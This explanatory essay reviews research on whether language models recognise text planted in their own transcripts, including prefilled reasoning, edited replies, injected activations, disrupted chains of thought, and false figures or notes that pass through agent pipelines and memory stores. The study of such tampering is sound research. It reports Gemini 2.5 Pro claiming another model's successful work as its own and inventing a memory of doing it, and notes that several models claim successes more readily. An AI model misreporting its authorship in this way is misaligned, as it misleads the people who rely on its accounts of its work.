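Tsui and Kumaran and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be less influenced by their own answers. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment on moral judgements in which models saw the same opinion attributed to different sources. Models adopted the opinion far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgement, and this effect depended on the word "your". The effect was large in older models but much weaker in the five newer ones.

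Telling a model that a text is its own also has a different effect from letting it read its own text without a label. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs that the prompt attributed to other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), by contrast, found no detectable extra preference in models for their own text over other models' text. It also cites a comparison in which 20 models judged texts of equal quality, and eight favoured their own texts while nine favoured the others. Models may therefore favour their own answers mainly because a role marker or a word like "your" labels the answers as theirs, and much less because they recognise anything in the wording.

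## Can a model tell that it did not write its earlier words?

A model can give its own statements less weight only if it can tell which statements are its own. The role marker isn't enough, because someone else can write the text under it, as happened in most of the experiments on planted errors. If models recognise that they didn't write such text, the blind spot and the imitation of wrong totals show how they handle other writers' mistakes, and their own mistakes might affect them differently.

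Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using matters of taste, where no answer is false, so a model can't reject the planted text by checking a fact.

### Arguing for the other option

The researchers had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about everyday choices, such as indie versus blockbuster games, and asked each model every question in seven wordings. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then edited the model's side of the transcript to include text that argued for the other option. This text was a piece of reasoning that broke off mid-sentence, the opening of an answer, or a complete earlier reply. In control trials, the model's side contained only its own text.

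After the model replied, another model judged whether the reply had moved away from the planted position. Most such replies returned to the usual answer, but hedging also counted. Finally, the researchers asked the tested model whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

For these answers they report balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{P(\text{"not me"} \mid \text{planted}) + P(\text{"me"} \mid \text{own})}{2}$$

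The score averages the share of planted text that a model disowns and the share of its own text that it accepts, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Opus 4.5 scored 67.6% on planted reasoning. It never disowned its own text, so it must have disowned 35.2% of the planted reasoning (2 × 67.6 − 100). It returned to its usual answer in 48.6% of these trials. It disowned planted openings about as often as planted reasoning, but only 9% of complete earlier replies that were planted.

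Opus 4.5 did much better when the question gave it more help, and it disowned 95% of the planted reasoning under the strongest questioning. But in 97% of the cases where it recognised planted reasoning and explained why, it cited an odd format or structure. It mainly cited the visible marker at the start of the reasoning, which stands out because Opus 4.5 seldom shows its reasoning when it answers a casual question. The marker may not explain everything. The paper's examples of untouched replies also show visible reasoning, yet the model's balanced accuracy was 96% when it could reason before answering, which means it wrongly disowned at most 8% of its own replies.

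### Noticing is not the same as resisting

A model's ability to recognise planted text was almost unrelated to how often it moved away from the planted position (r = 0.08 across models, kinds of planted text and directions of argument). In 28% of trials, Opus 4.5 said it had not written the opening of an answer but still followed it. In another 12%, it moved away from the planted position but said it had written the opening.

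The table breaks down Opus 4.5's trials with planted reasoning by percentage. Wang and colleagues report the 11% and 25% figures, and the other two follow from the totals above.

| | Returned to its usual answer | Followed the planted text |
|---|---:|---:|
| Said the text was not its own | 24 | 11 |
| Said the text was its own | 25 | 40 |

Here noticing and resisting were somewhat related. Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in about 69% of the trials in which it disowned the text (24 of 35) and 38% of the others (25 of 65). The correlation of 0.08 is between averages for different models and conditions, which can be unrelated even when the outcomes of individual trials are related.

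Noticing the tampering may not have caused the model to return to its usual answer, though. The question about authorship came last, when the transcript already contained the model's answer. In one trial, the planted reasoning favoured saltwater, but Opus 4.5 chose freshwater. It later cited this contradiction as a sign of tampering, so returning to its usual answer had given it evidence that someone else wrote the reasoning.

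The model could also reject a view and still accept that it had written it. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 weightier items, including moral judgements and statements that the model might make about itself. With planted reasoning, Opus 4.5 abandoned the planted position in 86.8% of trials, but its balanced accuracy at judging authorship fell to 52.7%, close to chance. In one trial, a planted reply claimed that it is wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed the verdict and said that its first response had been "overthinking it". Similarly, people with non-believed memories still remember an event after they stop believing it happened.

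A model can therefore recover from a bad statement without identifying where the statement came from, as long as its own answer is firm enough. Opus 4.5 followed the planted text more often on questions it had answered less consistently across the seven wordings, but it was no better or worse at recognising that it had not written the text.

### Style gives the author away

In the main test, the tested model had written the planted text itself, in response to a separate instruction to argue for a particular option. A model that failed to disown the text was therefore claiming words it had written, though not as an answer to the user.

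To test the effect of style, the researchers had four other models reword the planted text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds that Opus 4.5 would disown the text by 4.7, enough to raise a probability of 35% to about 72%. The rewording barely affected whether the model followed the text.

The direction of the argument had the opposite pattern. When the text argued against Opus 4.5's usual preference rather than for it, the odds that the model would disown the text were only 1.7 times as high, but the odds that it would abandon the planted position were 32 times as high.

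The factor of 32 shows that Opus 4.5 has stable preferences, which the researchers had selected for, but not that it recognised the unusual preference as somebody else's. A model that ignored planted text completely would leave the planted position whenever the text supported the unusual option and never when it supported the usual one. The small effect of style on resistance is more informative, because nothing in the design guaranteed it.

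Style mattered for all three Claude models, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash disowned text mainly when the text argued against the model's preference, regardless of who had worded it. Four other models disowned almost nothing, so the researchers tried some absurd styles to see whether these models could recognise foreign text at all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 disowned 99.7% of texts in pirate dialect, whereas DeepSeek V3 disowned none of 2,076.

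The models disowned planted reasoning less often when its writer had five of the target model's ordinary answers to imitate. In that comparison, Opus 4.5's rate fell from 34% to 6%, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4%. Both models had apparently relied mostly on the planted text's unfamiliar style to recognize that it wasn't theirs.

This makes it less likely that the results on planted errors depend on models recognising that they didn't write the text. In the running sum, each planted reply is a single number, so it has no style to recognise. The longer solutions in Tsui's maths tests could have seemed unfamiliar, since other models had written or edited them. But if style affects resistance as little there as it did with preferences, it shouldn't have changed the results much. The preference result may not carry over to maths, because correcting a sum requires finding a mistake, whereas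 a model can return to a preference without finding one.

### Recognition mostly happens on request

Models seldom mentioned planted text unless someone asked about it. In another test, Wang and colleagues made versions of 198 existing conversations with one reply replaced by text from a different source. They asked 14 models to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited a given reply. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and would rate a randomly chosen replaced reply higher than a randomly chosen untouched one about 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 Mini would do so only 34% of the time, which is worse than chance.

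When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, fewer than 1% of the replies mentioned any tampering. In one conversation about coping with a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced the model's reply with an apology for not knowing a software tool called LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 gave this reply a 100 when asked to rate it, but did not mention it when continuing the conversation.

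This test is a weak measure of self-recognition because the tested models hadn't written the untouched replies either. A model could do well by noticing that one reply didn't fit the others.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested models on texts shown outside any conversation, without the help a conversation provides. It reports that most models were right less than 90% of the time when asked whether they had written a text. With ten models as possible authors, a model that always said "no" would be right about 90% of the time. Most models did say "no" to nearly everything, and when they had to name the author, they did about as well as guessing.

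### Taking credit for working code

For a more natural test, Wang and colleagues had six models work through ordinary programming tasks and hold simulated everyday chats. They then showed each model its own transcripts and other models' transcripts, and asked whether it had produced the messages. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for the simplest wording of the question. For the Claude models, the researchers left out transcripts by other Claude models.

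| Model | Coding | Everyday chats |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0 | 51.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 74.0 |

No model did well on both coding transcripts and chats, although a general ability to recognise its own work should help with both. Opus 4.5 was good at coding transcripts and close to chance on chats, and GPT-5.2 was the other way round.

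This is partly because some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, claimed successful work more readily than failed work. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro read a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had repaired a program and the final test had passed. Gemini claimed the work as its own and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." It then recounted the steps, though its only source for them was the transcript.

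Such a bias can be a reasonable guess. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 70% of the tasks and the other models 50%, and that half of the transcripts are its own. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a successful transcript is its own is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.58$$

The probability that the model wrote a failed transcript is 0.375. But a model that reasons this way is using information about its abilities, and will attribute good work to itself no matter who wrote it. This bias is unfortunate for a model that has to discount its own mistakes, since it would attribute the transcripts containing them to someone else.

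Claude Opus 4.6 had a different bias. It answered "not me" to nearly all of the coding transcripts, including most of its own successes. However, its balanced accuracy rose to 86.3% when the question included an explanation of how foreign text can get into a transcript and a list of signs to look for. A model that always answered "not me" would score 50%, so Opus 4.6 did distinguish its own work from that of others with this wording. The same wording lowered Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 71.0% to 67.0%.

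Some models also had clues unrelated to writing style. The software that stored the transcripts had added tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. People who viewed the transcripts couldn't see these tags, but the tested models could, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it hadn't written a message. Removing the tags changed Opus 4.5's attribution rate on the chats by 24 percentage points. On the coding transcripts, the rate moved the other way by about four transcripts out of 47, which could easily be chance.

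### A word out of place

People can use traces of mental effort to recognise an idea as their own. A model might be able to use its earlier predictions in a similar way, since it could in principle check whether they matched the words in its turn of the conversation.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first released by Anthropic in October 2025, tested whether the company's Claude models could tell that they had not written a word in their earlier output. Lindsey asked the model to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, then replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that it had been an accident.

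Lindsey then altered the model's activations. He got a pattern for "bread" by recording the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. He added this pattern to the activations while the model read the original sentence, before the point where "bread" appeared in its turn. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted more often that it had intended the word, and in some cases it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

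The "apology rate" was the share of trials in which the model called the word accidental or unintended. Another model judged the replies and didn't count a reply as an apology if the model first said it meant the word and then took that back. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Lindsey found a lower apology rate when the added pattern matched the word than when there was no added pattern or the pattern was for an unrelated word, so the fall wasn't just an effect of adding any pattern. Adding the matching pattern later, while the model read the question about its intention, had no similar effect.

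In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest when Lindsey added the pattern slightly past the middle of the model's layers. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest falls in the apology rate, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. But this comparison used each model's largest fall across all the layers and strengths Lindsey tried. With only 50 trials per setting, the largest of many results will be partly due to luck, so the smaller falls may mean little.

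### Did the model consult an earlier intention?

Lindsey infers that some models refer back to what they had been about to say. The timing supports this, since the pattern worked only if it was there before the word.

A model could also ignore its earlier predictions and work out afresh what it would have said. Adding the pattern might influence that too. If the pattern made the sentence seem partly about bread, "bread" would be a natural association, and the model could accept the word without consulting any intention. Lindsey checked that the model could still repeat the sentence word for word, so the pattern hadn't overwritten the text, but it might still have changed what the text suggested to the model. Lindsey notes that a pattern may carry meanings other than the intended one, and that models never encounter such interventions in training.

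There is a similar dispute about experiments in which a model has to say whether researchers have inserted a concept into its activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reproduced this ability in an open model, Qwen-32B. It also describes work in which models couldn't reliably tell such an insertion from a matching change to the text they read. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect the insertions but questions whether they represent their own states. The models might just react to something irregular and report it.

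A reaction to irregularity could be quite useful for telling a model's own words from planted ones, since a word that the preceding text made very improbable is more likely to come from someone else. But this method would miss a planted word that fits well. It would also wrongly classify one of the model's own words as planted if the software had happened to draw an improbable one.

### More certain after its own words

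A model's next prediction also depends on whether it has been reading its own text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this by the entropy of the prediction, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and about 0.69 if two are equally likely.

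Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then read all the answers as if they were in its own turn. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, which rules out the explanation that one model writes more predictable text than the rest. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. Llama-3.1-70B showed no difference before it was trained as a chat model.

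A model's own text consists largely of words it found probable, so little of that text surprises it. G. and Lindsey found that the models they tested internally track how surprising the latest token was, and that changing this signal changed the entropy of the next prediction. Familiar wording may therefore make a model more certain even if the model makes no judgement about who wrote it.

The models could also say when someone had planted part of their reply, but G. and Lindsey found that they used a different mechanism for this, which became active only just before they gave their verdict. This could help explain why Wang and colleagues' models almost never mentioned a replaced reply unless asked. But the two studies mostly tested different models, and nobody has yet traced what happens inside a model when it returns to its usual preference.

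## False steps in reasoning traces and saved notes

A reasoning model can make a mistake partway through its chain of thought and still find it before answering. Before reasoning models existed, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested what models do after such mistakes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They prompted a model with 175 billion parameters to think step by step about multiple-choice questions. They then had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and let the first model rewrite the rest and answer.

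One question asked what percentage of an invented population owns at least four TVs. In that population, 30% own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The rewritten sentence had 20% instead of 24%, and the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options. It chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

The effect varied widely across eight sets of questions. Lanham and colleagues used an index that is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the mistake could appear. The index ranged from 0.07 for easy science questions to 0.52 for algebra problems. Some answers would have changed even without the mistake, because the model generated the rest of its reasoning afresh, with words selected partly at random.

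The model may not have noticed a mistake even when its answer stays the same. It answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly without any reasoning, so it could ignore a false step. A false step can do more harm when a model relies more on its written reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), planted mistakes changed 9.6% of answers after an ordinary chain of thought, but 28.7% and 33.6% with two methods that split the question into smaller ones.

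### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested five R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers planted one of four kinds of text at the start of the chain of thought:

- rambling with no information about the problem
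- a solution to an unrelated question
- a solution to a slightly altered version of the question
- a wrong solution to the question itself

The models could then continue reasoning with no set limit. In a separate test, the researchers showed the models the same texts and asked, for example, whether a text answered the given question or a different one.

The larger models recognised unrelated solutions almost every time. But when such a solution was planted in their own chain of thought, they often continued from it. Without planted text, every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly on average. In the worst case, planted text made a model lose 92% of its original accuracy.

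The models did badly on both the recognition and recovery tests when given wrong solutions to the right question. They tended to accept any solution that addressed the question, and they had instructions not to solve it themselves, which made checking harder. The study is therefore weaker evidence of a gap between recognition and recovery for false steps than for text that changes the subject.

Larger models were not always more accurate. When the researchers planted only the first 10% of an unrelated solution, the smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's. Two other families of reasoning models, s1.1 and EXAONE Deep, showed a similar pattern. A general instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution helped much more, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal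 level.

### When models recover almost every time

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found near-perfect recovery in most cases. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had already solved. They cut each model's correct reasoning off at one of five points and added one of several disturbances, such as a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted a problem as solved if at least five of the answers were correct.

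In one example, the planted text claimed that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. The model replied that this wasn't quite right and went back to the equation in the problem. The strongest models still solved more than 99% of problems after five wrong steps, with some of the models' own reasoning between one wrong step and the next.

Another model wrote those steps, so some of them may not have been wrong. The paper's printed example of a wrong step correctly restates the problem. But this can't explain why the models recovered from the invented facts or from text unrelated to the problem.

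The two studies tested different situations. Yang and colleagues' wrong solutions were complete and often included a final answer, so little in them prompted the model to continue, as with "The answer is 3" in Tsui's experiment. They also used only questions that a small model had got wrong at least once in five attempts. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted sound reasoning about problems that the models could solve, and the models could still build on everything before the interruption. We expect models to recover better under those conditions than in ordinary use.

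Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's interrupted reasoning. QwQ-32B solved 99.3% of problems when it continued its own reasoning and 97.1% when it continued a 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The smaller model solved 65.3% when it continued its own reasoning and 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's. Recovery depended far more on which model continued the reasoning than on which model had started it.

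### How rewards can teach revision

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to revise its work even if the reward depends only on the final answer. Let $R$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common method changes the model's parameters in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b)\,\nabla \log p(y \mid q)\right]$$

where $q$ is the question, $y$ is everything the model wrote in response, and $b$ is the average reward. Texts that earn more than the average become more probable, and texts that earn less become less probable.

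Suppose that after a false step, a model goes back and checks its work 10% of the time (the figures are invented). It reaches the right answer 80% of the time when it goes back and 5% of the time when it carries on. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0, the average reward after the false step is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. Going back averages 0.675 more than that and carrying on averages 0.075 less, so training makes going back more likely. Training the model on its own output also addresses exposure bias.

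*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a model restarted just before its first error in a failed attempt sometimes reached the right answer. This is evidence that the error was avoidable, but it doesn't show whether the model could have recovered after making it.

Training also stalls when a model solves nearly every problem, because $R$ then almost always equals $b$. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses this by starting the model partway through a failed attempt. The researchers say this helps it recover from early mistakes. They tested recovery on the models' own wrong answers, cut off at various points, so the doubts about planted text don't apply.

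A reward for the final answer doesn't discourage useless checking, because a model that already has the right answer earns the same reward whether it stops or checks three more times. The recovery experiments also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The R1-Distill models, for instance, learned by imitating the output of a model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Looking beyond the word "Wait"

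Researchers have often measured self-correction by counting certain words, although a model can write those words without correcting anything. According to *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 counted ten words as signs of reflection, including "wait", "but" and "check".

Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed to recover after being given the beginning of a solution to an unrelated problem. In 29 of them, it reconsidered only some detail of that problem. In 16 of 30 successes, the model noticed that it was working on the wrong question. In nine, it returned to the right question only when it wrote its final response, and in five it was right by chance.

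Von Recum and colleagues had a model judge whether each sentence expressed doubt about the reasoning before it. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after planted errors or irrelevant text and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, the share fell to 7.6% in what the tested model wrote next. Accuracy also dropped more consistently than after any other change. The paraphrase seems to have removed the reasoning's hesitant style. These results suggest that doubt helps models recover, though the new style may have harmed them in other ways too. Most models also wrote much less after an early paraphrase.

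The timing of the doubt also matters. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer during reasoning. A "wait" that comes before this probability jumps can lead to a new approach, while one that comes after usually begins a check of a solution the model has already found.

*First Try Matters* (2025) compares the successive answers within a chain of thought. More than 90% of the models' reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. These percentages may make self-correction look rarer than it is, because they include reflections on answers that were already right. The share of wrong first answers that models later correct would be more informative.

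### From a figure to a conclusion

A false claim can also pass from one model to the next. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied this in a four-stage financial pipeline. Each stage used a copy of GPT-4o-mini, and every copy after the first read only the text from the stage before. The first copy extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, and the third wrote a report. The fourth reviewed the report for consistency but had no access to the filings.

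The researchers altered 346 figures in the first stage's output, then checked the output of every stage in two ways. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of altered figures that each check detected.

| Stage | GPT-4o | Number-checking program | At least one of them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
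| Extracted figures | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Calculations | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Report | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewed report | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

In the end, 82 falsehoods (23.7%) got past both checks. In Singh and Pawar's example, the altered text gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second stage calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The third writes that Boeing faced "significant cost headwinds" and links the rise to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis.

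If the report used the correct figure for the previous year, about $65.7 billion, then Boeing's costs fell by 4% and the report explains a rise that never happened. Anyone with the filing can check the $71.2 billion, but to check the 8.3% they also need the previous year's figure and have to repeat the calculation. A sentence that says only that supply problems increased costs gives them no number to check.

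The falling detection rates don't measure this loss alone, because some false figures may have dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 60.7% of the planted figures were still in the final report when nobody checked anything. But a conclusion based on a figure can remain after the figure disappears.

In that experiment, Singh and Pawar also compared a single check at the end with a check after each of the first three stages. The final check left 58.4% of the falsehoods in place, and the repeated checks left 16.2%. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But their final check couldn't correct anything because no stage followed it, whereas the earlier checks passed corrections on to the next stage. A fairer test would let a model revise the report after the final check. The first of the repeated checks caught 75.4% of the falsehoods.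 This is good evidence for checking figures before anyone calculates with them.

### Notes that an agent writes for itself

A single agent can also pass a false claim to itself. Because its context is limited, it may write notes, delete the older text and read the notes later. *KEEPER* (2026) describes one such case in a simulated environment. The agent was in the kitchen with an empty metal pot, but it had noted that it was in the bathroom and that the pot held an unknown substance. When it updated the notes, it corrected its location but kept the false claim about the pot.

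The false claim stayed in the notes through several more updates, although the agent kept observing that the pot was empty. Then the wording became ambiguous, and eventually the claim disappeared without the agent ever noting that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the location in the notes became wrong again. Contrary evidence was in the context each time, so the agent didn't need to remember anything to correct its notes.

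Rewriting notes doesn't always introduce the kinds of errors found in people's memories. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent studied lists of related words, as in the experiments where people falsely remember "bread", and then repeatedly rewrote its notes. It never claimed to have studied the related word missing from each list, whereas people claim this about as often as they recognise words that were on the list. An agent whose notes preserve a list can check it instead of relying on whether a word seems familiar.

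Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran a controlled comparison of agents that kept records of past tasks and drew general rules from them. One version used each set of rules once and discarded it, while the other saved the rules for later tasks. Discarding the rules gave better results in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on simulated household tasks, where it completed 54.7% when it discarded its rules and 26.7% when it kept them.

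Saved rules may do harm because they are false, or because they suit one task but not another. To test the content of the rules, the researchers gave a different agent correct or incorrect ones that GPT-5.5 had written. The agent completed 40% of 30 programming tasks with correct rules, 20% with incorrect rules and 23% with none. It completed only about one fewer task with incorrect rules than with none, a difference too small to be sure of.

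The researchers also suspected that bad rules produce more bad rules. An agent could follow a false rule, record what it did, and later draw the same rule from the record, even after deleting the original. They called a rule suspect if agents succeeded less often when they had it. In most of the settings they examined, rules drawn from records made under a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves. But agents may have consulted suspect rules on harder tasks, which would also lower their success rate. Nobody has yet shown by experiment that one false rule causes another.

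### When false notes become the majority

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied false claims that build up over many rounds. In each round, a model read a few records from a store, answered a question and added its answer to the store as a new record. It never deleted anything. If the store has $n$ records, of which a share $f$ are false, and the model's next record is false with probability $g$, the expected new share is

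$$\frac{nf + g}{n+1} = f + \frac{g - f}{n+1}$$

The false share therefore tends to rise when $g$ is greater than $f$ and fall when $g$ is smaller. If six of ten records are false and the model writes a false one 80% of the time, the next record raises the expected false share from 60% to about 62%. If the model writes a false one 40% of the time, the expected share falls to about 58%.

The models were more likely to repeat a falsehood when more of the records they had just read contained it. As a result, most stores of records ended up either almost entirely false or largely true. Among 220 runs that began with 90% false records, only 3.6% ended between these outcomes, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. The first few rounds usually determined which way a store went. Stronger models were also susceptible, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's store became mostly false in all 20 of its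 runs.

Prior learning partly protected models from false records. When given only false records about real facts, such as the capitals of countries, models repeated the falsehood 71.1% of the time for the facts they had learned least well and 41.1% of the time for those they had learned best. These rates depend on how the model retrieves records. The main experiments picked records at random, and choosing them by similarity to the question changed the share of record stores that became mostly false by 50 percentage points.

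The researchers tried a filter that accepted only records consistent with the rest of the store. The filter made the problem worse because, once most records were false, it kept out the true ones. They also marked each record with its origin, which helped only when the mark was related to whether the record was true.
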